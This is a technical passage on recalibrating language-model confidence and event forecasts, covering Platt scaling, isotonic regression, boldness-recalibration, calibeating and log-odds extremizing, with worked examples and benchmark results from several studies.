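The number of wrong answers in the calibration set often matters more than its total size. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected token confidence on mathematics problems and found that 50 examples were enough for a substantial improvement. They needed fewer examples for the harder problems. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 82% of the problems in one easier set and 35% in the hard one, so 50 random examples contain about 9 errors if drawn from the easier set and 32 if drawn from the hard one. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately including more errors when labels are scarce. This lowers the fitted intercept, so the practitioner has to add the difference back. For example, if the set includes every wrong answer but only a quarter of the right ones, the practitioner adds ln 4, or 1.39, to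 the fitted intercept.

Pooling data from several models or tasks is a poor way to get a larger fitting set. In the 14 rows of Shen's experiment where the fitted temperature stayed below the limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for all rows, 0.155 with one for each test, and 0.072 with one for each combination of model and test. Using a map fitted to a different model can be worse than using none. When Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic map to Qwen3 4B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems, the ECE rose by 0.458.

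Platt scaling on the log-odds is the sensible default. The table gives rough guidance on when to use another method, assuming the answers are independent and come from one model, one prompt and one kind of question.

| Calibration data | Shape of the error | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 50 answers, or fewer than about 10 right or 10 wrong | Any | A shift only: Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1 |
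| 50 to about 1,000 answers | Shift, stretch, compression or a mixture | Platt scaling on the log-odds |
| 50 or more yes-or-no forecasts | Too extreme or too cautious on both sides of 50%, with no shift | Temperature scaling |
| Several hundred forecasts on both sides of 50% | A different stretch at each end | Beta calibration |
| More than about 1,000 answers, with at least 200 right and 200 wrong | A rising curve that Platt scaling misses | Isotonic regression |
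| At least 200 answers at each common level | A curve that falls somewhere, such as at 50% | One observed frequency per level |

If most answers have the same stated confidence, the choice of map hardly matters, because every map with an intercept will move that confidence close to the observed frequency of correct answers. If accuracy varies by topic at the same stated confidence, the map needs the topic as an input as well.

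A practitioner can use cross-validation to choose between two plausible maps. They divide the calibration questions into five parts, fit each map to four of them, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. The score should be the Brier or logarithmic score, since constant forecasts can get a good ECE. Unless the more flexible map scores better by more than the noise between the five parts, the simpler one is the better choice. The practitioner then refits the chosen map to the whole calibration set.

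## What correction does to sharpness

Correction can raise or lower the sharpness of a model's forecasts. A map that turns a stated 95% into 80%, for example, makes them look more cautious. A strictly increasing map does not make the forecasts less informative, because it preserves the ranking of the answers and so leaves discrimination unchanged. Resolution also stays the same, and no function of the stated number alone could raise it.

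### Ranking and the choice of answers to accept

A map g is strictly increasing if a higher stated number always gives a higher corrected one. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope both meet this condition. AUROC compares every right answer i with every wrong answer j:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\Big(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Big),$$

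where $s$ is the stated number, $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the right and wrong answers, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If g is strictly increasing, $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$, and equal numbers stay equal. Every term in the sum is therefore the same after correction, and so is the AUROC.

The same reasoning covers selective answering, where a user accepts the answers above some threshold and sends the rest to a person. The answers with $s \ge t$ are exactly those with $g(s) \ge g(t)$. Any combination of *coverage* (the share of answers accepted) and error rate that the user could get from the stated numbers is available from the corrected ones, and no new combination appears. In the 1,000-answer example there are three:

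| Stated threshold | Corrected threshold | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 100% | 32% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 27.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Correction helps the user pick a row, because the corrected threshold has a meaning, but it doesn't improve the rows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which compares confidence signals for models that call software tools, likewise says that recalibration changes where to put the threshold but not which signal is preferable. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested this on models that look for defects and vulnerabilities in code, and found that post-hoc calibration greatly reduced calibration error and Brier scores but usually improved selective prediction only marginally. A team that wants fewer errors at the same coverage has to change the ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists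 ranking as a separate source of error that monotone calibration doesn't affect.

The invariance can fail in practice. Isotonic regression creates ties by merging different confidence levels, and rounding or capping the corrected numbers also creates ties. A negative fitted slope reverses the ranking and usually means something is wrong with the data. Temperature scaling over several options can reorder answers to different questions, because each corrected number depends on the probabilities of all the options for that question. Suppose a model splits one question 50–50 between two options and gives another question 45% for one option and 11% for each of five others. At a temperature of 0.5, the top answer to the first question stays at 50%, while the top answer to the second rises from 45% to 77%.

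### The limit on resolution

Let $q(s)$ be the true frequency of correct answers at stated level $s$. Resolution is the variance of $q(S)$ across answers, where $S$ is the stated number of a randomly chosen answer. After correction, the answers that share a corrected number $G = g(S)$ have a frequency equal to the average of $q$ over the stated levels that g sent there. The law of total variance then gives

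$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(q(S)\big)}_{\text{resolution before}} = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[q(S)\mid G]\big)}_{\text{resolution after}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(q(S)\mid G)\big]}_{\text{lost by merging}} .$$

The last term can't be negative, so resolution can't rise. If g sends different stated levels to different corrected levels, the last term is zero and resolution stays the same. If a map merged the 60% and 80% levels of the example, those 500 answers would share a frequency of 56%, and resolution would fall from 0.0156 to 0.0144.

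Keeping resolution is a weaker condition than keeping the ranking. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 answers given 40% confidence and on 40 of 100 given 50%. The AUROC is 0.40, worse than guessing. Replacing each confidence level with its observed frequency swaps their order and raises the AUROC to 0.60, but resolution stays at 0.01. It doesn't change because the stated confidences already separated the more accurate group from the less accurate one, even though they were in the wrong order.

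Sun and colleagues proved that a recalibration map's squared error, compared with the ideal map, is the miscalibration it leaves plus the resolution it loses by merging forecasts. This gives a rule for choosing the number of bins in histogram binning with equal-count bins. More bins lose less resolution but make the observed frequency in each bin noisier. When the true curve rises smoothly, the best number of bins grows roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so it doubles when there is about eight times as much data.

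When a model states the same confidence for answers with different chances of being correct, the distinction between them is lost before any correction map is applied. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) counts this loss separately from the loss caused by merging different stated confidences. More information about the question can sometimes recover the distinction.

### When the spread narrows and when it widens

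A perfect relabelling of the running example replaces each stated level with its observed frequency:

| | Stated | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 60%, 80%, 95% | 50%, 60%, 80% |
| Brier score | 0.2273 | 0.2020 |
| Reliability term | 0.0253 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.0180 | 0.0156 |

The variance in the last row measures spread around the average forecast. The sharpness of 0.042 given earlier for this example measures distance from the base rate, and 0.024 of it came from the average forecast being 15.5 points too high. After relabelling, the average forecast equals the base rate, so the two measures agree.

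The last row also shows how to predict whether correction will narrow or widen the spread. Since the variance of calibrated forecasts equals their resolution, a perfect correction narrows the spread if the original variance was above the resolution and widens it if it was below. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an extreme case of hedging. It rains every other day, and a forecaster says 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one. These forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly but are too cautious. Relabelling them as 100% and 0% raises their variance from 0.0625 to 0.25, which was already their resolution, and cuts the Brier score from 0.0625 to zero.

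Correcting overconfidence usually reduces the spread of a model's stated probabilities, but it can also increase it. Suppose half of a model's answers have a stated confidence of 90% and the other half 98%, but only 50% of the first group and 84% of the second are correct. Correction then widens the gap between the groups from 8 percentage points to 34. It lowers both groups by about the same amount in log-odds, but a given difference in log-odds covers fewer percentage points near certainty than near 50%.

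### Seven systems before and after Platt scaling

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, measured all of these quantities before and after correction. Each test episode contains a biological hypothesis, for example that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain cell line. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The 6,000 episodes are split equally among three fields: drug effects on cancer cells, gene-editing screens and studies of human genetic variation. Half the hypotheses are true, and a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

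The seven systems were GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without written reasoning, and three versions of Ibis0, which is Qwen3 trained by Igoe and colleagues on this task with proper scoring rules. One Ibis0 version, the classifier, computes its probability directly instead of writing it. For each system and field, the researchers split the episodes at random into two halves, fitted Platt scaling on the log-odds to each half, and applied each fit to the other half, so that no episode was scored with a fit that included it.

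| System | Brier score | Reliability term | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 to 0.232 | 0.110 to 0.004 | 0.025 to 0.021 | 0.661 to 0.658 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 to 0.215 | 0.083 to 0.002 | 0.034 to 0.036 | 0.704 to 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 to 0.206 | 0.083 to 0.001 | 0.043 to 0.045 | 0.737 to 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 to 0.200 | 0.079 to 0.002 | 0.050 to 0.051 | 0.752 to 0.751 |
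| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 to 0.206 | 0.002 to 0.002 | 0.045 to 0.044 | 0.733 to 0.733 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 to 0.192 | 0.002 to 0.001 | 0.058 to 0.057 | 0.773 to 0.772 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 to 0.171 | 0.008 to 0.001 | 0.079 to 0.080 | 0.820 to 0.819 |

Before correction, the four systems without special training all scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%, even though they ranked the hypotheses much better than chance. Their stated probabilities were generally too low. After correction, all four beat the constant forecast, and almost all of the gain came from the reliability term, which fell by a factor of 26 to 80.

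The small changes in AUROC and resolution come from the procedure. Each field has two correction maps, one per half, so episodes from different halves can switch rank order, which changes AUROC. Igoe and colleagues measured resolution by grouping the forecasts into ten equal-width bins. Correction moves some forecasts across a bin edge, so measured resolution rose for some systems and fell for others, by at most 0.004. When binned resolution rises after Platt scaling, the forecasts contain no more information than before.

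After correction, the remaining gap in accuracy mostly reflects a difference in knowledge. The corrected classifier beats corrected Claude Opus 5 by 0.029 in Brier score, and their resolution also differs by 0.029. Of all the fields, correction helped Claude most on drug effects, improving its Brier score from 0.338 to 0.223. But its resolution there was only 0.026, so the corrected forecasts were still not much better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25.

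Both corrected frontier models scored about as well as the reasoning version of Ibis0, or slightly better. Training that version on the task had therefore achieved little that correcting a frontier model with two fitted numbers per field could not. However, the correction maps used known outcomes from the same field, which a new field would lack. Training carried over better in reliability. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability but essentially none of the improvement in resolution, so it had learned a usable probability scale but not the third field's biology.

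Unlike a map, prompting can change the order of the forecasts, because a new prompt produces new forecasts. Telling the models to start from a prior probability of 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their discrimination.

### Boldness-recalibration

Platt scaling lets the data decide how wide the corrected forecasts are. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, instead let the user trade some calibration for extra spread. They call the standard deviation of the forecasts *boldness* and maximize it subject to a minimum probability that the forecasts are calibrated. The method has four steps:

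1. Fit Platt scaling on the log-odds by maximum likelihood, and record the log-likelihood $\hat\ell$ of the outcomes under the corrected forecasts.
2. For any other slope and intercept, compute the corrected forecasts and their log-likelihood $\ell$, which is lower.
3. Convert the difference into a probability of calibration.
4. Among all slopes and intercepts whose probability is at least the chosen level $t$, such as 95%, take the pair that gives the largest standard deviation.

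The third step compares two hypotheses, one in which the forecasts need no further correction and one in which they need some other slope and intercept. Guthrie and Franck give both the same prior probability and approximate the evidence with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes the second hypothesis for its two free parameters. With $n$ outcomes, their formulas simplify to

$$P(\text{calibrated}\mid\text{data}) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat\ell-\ell}/n}.$$

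The probability is highest for the maximum-likelihood fit, where it is $n/(n+1)$. Guthrie and Franck later released an R package, BRcal, that starts from this fit and searches outwards with a constrained optimizer. This is on average 139 times faster than their original grid search.

The main example uses the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's probabilities of a home win for all 868 regular-season games of the 2020–21 National Hockey League season. Home teams won 53% of the games. The control is a set of 868 random numbers drawn from the same range, representing a forecaster who knows nothing about hockey.

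| Forecasts | Probability of calibration | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, original | 0.990 | 0.091 | 26–78% |
| After Platt scaling | 0.999 | 0.124 | 18–84% |
| Boldness-recalibrated at 95% | 0.950 | 0.165 | 10–91% |
| Boldness-recalibrated at 80% | 0.800 | 0.173 | 9–92% |
| Random numbers, original | 0.000 | 0.146 | 26–77% |
| After Platt scaling | 0.999 | 0.011 | 51–56% |
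| Boldness-recalibrated at 95% | 0.950 | 0.058 | 43–64% |

The AUROC stayed at 0.65 for every version of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts and at 0.51 for every version of the random ones. Accepting a 95% probability of calibration considerably increased the spread of FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, and accepting 80% increased it very little further.

### Spread without resolution

Guthrie and Franck argue that forecasts close to the base rate give people little to act on, and that giving up a little calibration lets them examine riskier predictions responsibly. For instance, an event planner may want an informed worst case for the weather on a given day. The argument is most persuasive when a forecaster is known to hedge and there are few outcomes, because a somewhat steeper slope than the fitted one is then also consistent with the data.

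But the hockey example contains two changes. The first, which raised the standard deviation from 0.091 to 0.124, removed hedging and also raised the probability of calibration. Only the second, from 0.124 to 0.165, sacrificed calibration for sharpness, using a slope of 1.96 where the outcomes supported 1.40.

Stretching the forecasts spreads them out without adding information, and it leaves their ranking and resolution unchanged. Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* that calibrated forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperature, differ in sharpness only because of the information behind them. For example, data from more weather stations gives sharper forecasts.

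Guthrie and Franck's table shows the Brier score improving from 0.235 after Platt scaling to 0.233 at the 95% setting. Binned resolution also rose, from 0.014 to 0.018, but a strictly increasing map can raise it only by moving forecasts across bin edges. The listed Brier scores match the sum of the binned terms to within rounding, so the improvement is probably an effect of the bins.

In the control, Platt scaling correctly narrowed the random numbers to between 51% and 56%. Boldness-recalibration then widened that range to between 43% and 64%, still with a stated 95% probability of calibration. Guthrie and Franck rightly emphasize that this is narrower than the original range, but a reader who saw 43% for one game and 64% for another would believe that the forecaster could tell them apart.

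The 95% figure is also more lenient than it sounds. A likelihood-ratio test in the paper's supplement checks whether forecasts need a different slope or intercept. For forecasts at the limit of what boldness-recalibration allows, its p-value on the fitting data works out at

$$p = \frac{t}{(1-t)\,n},$$

which is 19/n when t is 95%. For the hockey games that is 0.02, so a conventional test at the 5% level would reject the calibration of forecasts that the method rates as 95% likely to be calibrated. The same happens with any calibration set of more than 380 outcomes. The two verdicts differ because the penalty in the information criterion grows with the sample size.

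In the running example, a 95% setting gives forecasts of about 41%, 59% and 82%, where Platt scaling gives 48%, 62% and 80%. The standard deviation of the forecasts rises from 0.125 to 0.165, resolution stays at 0.0156, and the Brier score worsens slightly, from 0.202 to 0.204. The added loss falls on particular decisions. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that the miscalibration of a set of forecasts, measured with the scoring rule that a decision implies, equals the *regret* of someone who acts on them. Regret is the loss that person could have avoided by choosing the best fixed action for each forecast level. If accepting a wrong answer loses 9 units and rejecting a correct one loses 11, a user should accept answers only when the forecast is above 45%. With the bolder forecasts, that user rejects the 200 answers at 41%. Half of those are correct, so rejecting them loses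 1,100 units, whereas accepting them would have lost 900. A user with a threshold of 75% would lose nothing from the change, because all three forecasts stay on the same side of it, but whoever publishes the bolder forecasts rarely knows every user's threshold.

Even among perfectly calibrated forecasters, more spread isn't better for every purpose. Foster and Hart compare two such forecasters over ten days, with the event happening on five of them. One forecaster says 20% five times and 80% five times. The other says 50% six times and is certain, and right, on the remaining four days. The second has the larger variance (0.10 against 0.09) and the better Brier score. But someone who has to bet on yes or no each day would lose three bets with the second forecaster and only two with the first.

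For most uses, the maximum-likelihood map therefore needs no further adjustment. A planner who needs a worst case can keep the corrected probability as the forecast and take the worst case from an interval around it.

### Calibeating

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and gain calibration by discarding information. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence of expertise, and Foster and Hart asked whether a forecaster could become calibrated without losing expertise. They define *calibeating* as beating a forecaster's Brier score by at least the amount of that forecaster's miscalibration.

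Calibeating aims for the *refinement score*, the average variance of the outcomes within each forecast level. This score equals uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.2020 in the running example. A perfect relabelling reaches it but requires knowing all the outcomes, whereas calibeating has to issue each corrected forecast before its outcome is known.

The procedure is very simple. When the model states 80%, look up all the earlier occasions on which it stated 80%, and forecast the share of them that turned out true. The first time a level appears, any forecast will do, and the stated number is a sensible choice. For outcomes of 0 or 1 and a model that uses $m$ different stated numbers, the theorem says that after $t$ forecasts

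$$0 \;\le\; \text{Brier score of the corrected forecasts} - \text{refinement score of the stated ones} \;\le\; \frac{m(\ln t+1)}{t}.$$

The bound holds for every possible sequence of forecasts and outcomes, even one that an opponent chose to cause trouble. The proof looks at one level at a time. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the outcomes at that level and $\bar x_i$ the average of the first $i$. Foster and Hart show that

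$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac1i\Big)(x_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2 .$$

The left side is the squared error in hindsight. Without the factor in brackets, the right side would be the squared error of the running averages. The extra error from not knowing the future is therefore the sum of $(x_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2/i$. Each squared difference is at most 1, so this sum is at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n \le \ln n+1$. Adding up the bounds for all levels and dividing by $t$ gives the theorem.

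With 3 levels and 1,000 answers, the bound is 0.024, nearly as large as the reliability term the procedure is meant to remove. The typical increase in Brier score is much smaller. If the answers in the running example arrived in random order, the running averages would have a Brier score of about 0.207, compared with 0.227 for the stated numbers and 0.202 for the relabelling in hindsight. A model that uses 20 levels needs far more data, about 100,000 forecasts, to bring the bound down to 0.0025.

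In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed that the problem is equivalent to a standard online learning problem. Any algorithm that does nearly as well as the best constant forecast can replace the running average, with a separate copy running for each stated confidence level. They also proved that, for the Brier score, no method can guarantee an excess loss that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of forecasts.

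The running averages can have a good Brier score without being calibrated, because they keep changing and the procedure may issue hundreds of different numbers, each only once or twice. Foster and Hart's 2022 paper gives a second procedure that achieves both calibration and a good Brier score by running a randomized calibration method separately for each stated number. Miscalibration can lead to bad decisions, as in an example from their later paper. The outcomes alternate between no and yes, the model's stated confidence never changes, and a user bets on yes when the corrected forecast is at least 50% and on no otherwise. The running average is exactly 50% before each no and just below 50% before each yes, so the user loses every bet. Always betting the same way would have lost only half. The simple procedure does work for every proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast, but this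 excludes the score implied by a single threshold like the user's.

For language models, calibeating suits a service that gets feedback soon after each answer. It suits event forecasts less well, because many of them resolve months later and the running averages would lag behind. The guarantee also compares the procedure with the best fixed relabelling over the whole period. If a provider updates the model halfway through, that relabelling becomes easy to match, and an average over thousands of old answers will adjust slowly. After a single correct answer at a given confidence level, the procedure forecasts 100% for that level. Starting each level with a few imaginary past answers, correct at the rate given by Platt scaling, avoids this.

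## Correcting forecasts of future events

Forecasts of future events are often too close to 50% and need to be made more extreme, whereas confidence in answers usually needs lowering. One cause is hedging, where a model shades its estimate towards the middle. Another is averaging, which practitioners use to reduce the noise between repeated forecasts, but it also dilutes independent evidence. The usual remedy for both is extremizing, which multiplies the log-odds of a forecast by a number above 1. That number is hard to choose, as the same fixed coefficient improved one forecasting system in 2025 and worsened another in 2026.

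### Hedging in a model's written reasoning

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that Alur, Stadie and colleagues built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, independently search the news and each estimate a probability. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among them, runs further searches, and replaces their average with its own estimate if it reports high confidence in that estimate. Finally, the system extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%.

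Alur and colleagues give two examples of o3's reasoning to show why the last step is needed. In one, the model estimated the chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It put the historical rate of rises at about 61% and started at 62%, then listed risks, such as the Federal Reserve keeping interest rates high, and cut its estimate to 60%. It described 60% as slightly above the historical rate, although it was slightly below.

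The other question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for the 50-metre freestyle a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, and from this the model calculated a 0.13% chance of a new record in any week. That implies about a 99.4% chance that the record would last the month. The model answered 97%. It reasoned that swimmers often break records at major meets and that the pool in Paris was about to open, and it subtracted a final percentage point "to hedge" against remote possibilities.

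Both events happened, so any higher forecast looks better in hindsight. Evidence also supported some of the model's caution, since the Paris Olympics did fall within that month. If the historical rate of 61% was right for the bond index, 60% was an excellent forecast, and extremizing it would have made it worse. The examples show how a model's reasoning can move its forecasts towards 50%, but measuring how far those forecasts are from the right probabilities requires outcomes from many questions.

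Alur and colleagues think the hedging probably comes from post-training on human ratings, but they did not test this. They also tried changing the prompt, which mostly did not help.

### Why an average is too cautious

Suppose that an event has even prior odds and that two forecasters each have one piece of evidence. Each piece justifies a forecast of 70%, so each multiplies the odds by 7/3. If the two pieces are independent, meaning that once the outcome is fixed one tells you nothing about the other, the combined odds are

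$$1\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\frac{49}{9}\approx 5.4,$$

which is a probability of about 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%. On the log-odds scale, each forecast is 0.85 and the right answer is their sum, 1.69, so the average needs multiplying by 2. If both forecasters had read the same opinion poll, however, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% would be right. The correct multiplier depends on how much their information overlaps.

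Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated itself. A simple case shows why. Take $n$ calibrated forecasts that all have variance $v$ across questions, with a correlation of $\rho$ between any two. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance, so the average also has a covariance of $v$ with the outcome. But the average varies less than the individual forecasts do, because their differences partly cancel. A straight line fitted to outcomes against the average therefore has the slope

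$$\frac{v}{v\,[1+(n-1)\rho]/n}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The slope is above 1 unless the forecasts are perfectly correlated, so the average is too cautious. If the two forecasters above see evidence pointing to yes and to no equally often, their forecasts have a correlation of 0.16. The slope is then 1.72, which corrects an average forecast of 70% to 84%.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. The first is that each forecaster is rightly cautious, knowing that they have seen only some of the evidence, but the group as a whole has seen more. The second is that probabilities are bounded. Someone who ought to say 95% can err upwards by only 5 points but downwards by 95, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. Taking the median instead of the mean largely avoids the second effect but not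 the first.

Alur and colleagues' data are consistent with the ends of the scale having a strong effect in a human crowd and almost none among runs of one model. For a general public panel averaging 49 people per question, the median had a Brier score of 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586. For ten runs of o3, the median scored 0.1138 and the mean 0.1140.

Partial information is also a weaker reason to extremize repeated runs of one model, since the runs share their training and retrieve much of the same news. In the earlier example based on Murphy's market forecasts, single runs had a standard deviation of 0.094 around the noise-free forecast, which had a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions. The correlation between runs is therefore 0.82. If each run were calibrated, correcting the average of ten would take a slope of about 1.2. If instead the noise-free forecast were calibrated, single runs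 would be too extreme, and averaging would bring the slope up towards 1, so there would be no need to extremize.

### The coefficient of √3

Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied how to combine forecasts when nobody knows exactly how the experts' information overlaps. They assume that the experts share a prior probability, that each updates it correctly on private evidence, and that the person combining the forecasts knows the prior. The evidence must also have diminishing returns, so that one expert's evidence adds less when the others' is already known. Under these conditions, they prove a worst-case guarantee on the squared error if the average moves away from the prior by a factor of

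$$d=\frac{n\left(\sqrt{3n^2-3n+1}-2\right)}{n^2-n-1}.$$

For a single expert the factor is 1, so the forecast does not change. The factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows. The guarantee holds even when the experts' information overlaps unfavourably, so √3 is not an estimate of how much a typical language model hedges.

The AIA Forecaster uses √3 somewhat differently, moving forecasts away from 50% whatever the prior, but questions about the future often have a base rate other than 50%. For instance, *FutureEval Spring Results*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 67% of the yes-or-no questions in a 2026 tournament resolved to no. With a prior of 33%, a forecast of 40% is evidence in favour of the event, and multiplying its log-odds distance from the prior by √3 raises it to 45%. Multiplying its log-odds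 distance from 50% instead lowers it to 33%, which is the prior, so the forecast no longer reflects the evidence.

The AIA Forecaster also applies the coefficient to log-odds, whereas the theorem's correction applies it to the average probability itself. Using log-odds ensures that the result is a valid probability. Multiplying the distance between 80% and 50% by √3, for example, would give a forecast of 102%. However, the theorem's guarantee does not cover the log-odds version.

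Extremizing several forecasts on the log-odds scale means averaging their log-odds and multiplying by $d$:

$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Alur and colleagues show that this is Platt scaling of a geometric mean. Let $G$ be the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$, and $H$ the geometric mean of their complements $1-p_i$. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so the right side is $d\ln(G/H)$, and solving for the forecast gives

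$$\hat p=\frac{G^{d}}{G^{d}+H^{d}}.$$

With $d=1$, this is the pooled forecast $G/(G+H)$. Any other $d$ applies Platt scaling to it, with slope $d$ and an intercept of zero. For forecasts of 60% and 90%, $G$ is 0.735 and $H$ is 0.2, so the pooled forecast is 79%. Using $G$ alone, without the second geometric mean $H$, would give 73%. A coefficient of $d=\sqrt{3}$ raises the pooled forecast from 79% to 90%.

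Because the intercept is zero, a coefficient of √3 is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.58, and it cannot correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall.

A forecast of 70% has log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.468, or 81%. If such events really happen 84% of the time, the change improves the expected Brier score from 0.154 to 0.135. If they happen 65% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.230 to 0.254, and the forecaster would have done better by saying 50%, which scores 0.250. The break-even frequency is halfway between the old forecast and the new one:

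| Original forecast | After multiplying log-odds by √3 | Correction helps if the true frequency is above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 97% |

Correcting forecasts with a slope of √3 improves a model's score only if its ideal slope is above a threshold, which is between about 1.2 and 1.4 depending on the forecast. A model whose ideal slope is 1.15 is hedging, but a slope of √3 would make its score worse than no correction.

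### Tests on forecasting systems

Alur and colleagues compared corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. The forecasts used only information from before 21 July 2024. The table gives the Brier scores. For the middle column, the researchers fitted each correction to all the questions except the one being corrected. For the last column, they fitted it to an older set of forecasting questions from Halawi and colleagues.

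| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted to the same benchmark | Fitted to the older set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the average | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing of the ten forecasts | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line (least squares) | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |
| None | 0.1140 | 0.1140 | 0.1140 |

Platt scaling with the fixed coefficient improved the score by 0.0064, or 5.6%, nearly as much as fitting the map to the benchmark itself. With a map fitted to the older questions, the improvement fell to 0.0036 for Platt scaling and 0.0006 for isotonic regression. The isotonic map is more flexible, so more of its shape depended on the older questions, and it transferred less well to the benchmark.

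Some of the 0.0064 improvement may come from the supervisor. Alur and colleagues report 0.1076 for both the Platt-scaled average and the complete system, and in a separate comparison the supervisor alone reached 0.1125. If the 0.1076 includes the supervisor's effect, the correction itself contributed 0.0049.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. The coefficient moves forecasts in these ranges the furthest, by up to 12 percentage points. It hardly changes forecasts near 50%, and those near 0% and 100% have little room to move.

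Metaculus reported in May 2026 that logistic recalibration had improved the Brier scores of forecasts from two of its quarterly bot tournaments. The average gain was 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions (p < 0.001 for both). The same summary gives a gain of 0.0065 on 177 questions from applying Platt scaling to 539, an earlier forecasting system by Phan and colleagues.

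The tournament gain is more than twice the AIA Forecaster's, but it is not evidence that the bots hedged. A fitted logistic map can also lower forecasts that are too high or move overly extreme forecasts toward 50%, and Metaculus' summary does not give the fitted slope or intercept. The intercept might account for much of the gain, since about 70% of the platform's questions resolve to no and a bot that leans towards yes would benefit from a simple shift. Igoe and colleagues' test on biological hypotheses found such shifts in frontier models.

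The fixed coefficient of √3 failed in a later test. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a paper partly from the laboratory behind the AIA Forecaster, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searched the web. The test set contained 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, of which 243 came from prediction markets and the rest from datasets, and the two groups counted equally in the score. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The paper compares this with several other ways of processing the forecasts:

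| Method | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No processing | 0.1517 | – |
| A fine-tuned model revises the forecast after reading the reasoning on related questions | 0.1375 | −9.3% |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.6% |
| Smallest change that makes related forecasts logically consistent | 0.1474 | −2.8% |
| Shrinkage towards the average of related forecasts | 0.1503 | −0.9% |
| Log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1542 | +1.7% |
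| GPT-5.1 revises related forecasts to make them consistent | 0.1577 | +4.0% |

Yuan and colleagues do not report whether the 0.0025 worsening was statistically significant. It is clearer that extremizing did not bring the gain it had brought the AIA Forecaster, while averaging did help. The fine-tuned model's lead over the ten-run average was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so averaging repeated runs alone achieved most of the best method's gain.

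The fine-tuned model's gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when it received the questions and probabilities but not the reasoning behind them. The gain was 9.7% when the model was trained without a reward for logical consistency. Its advantage therefore came mainly from the evidence in the written reasoning, which a correction map does not use.

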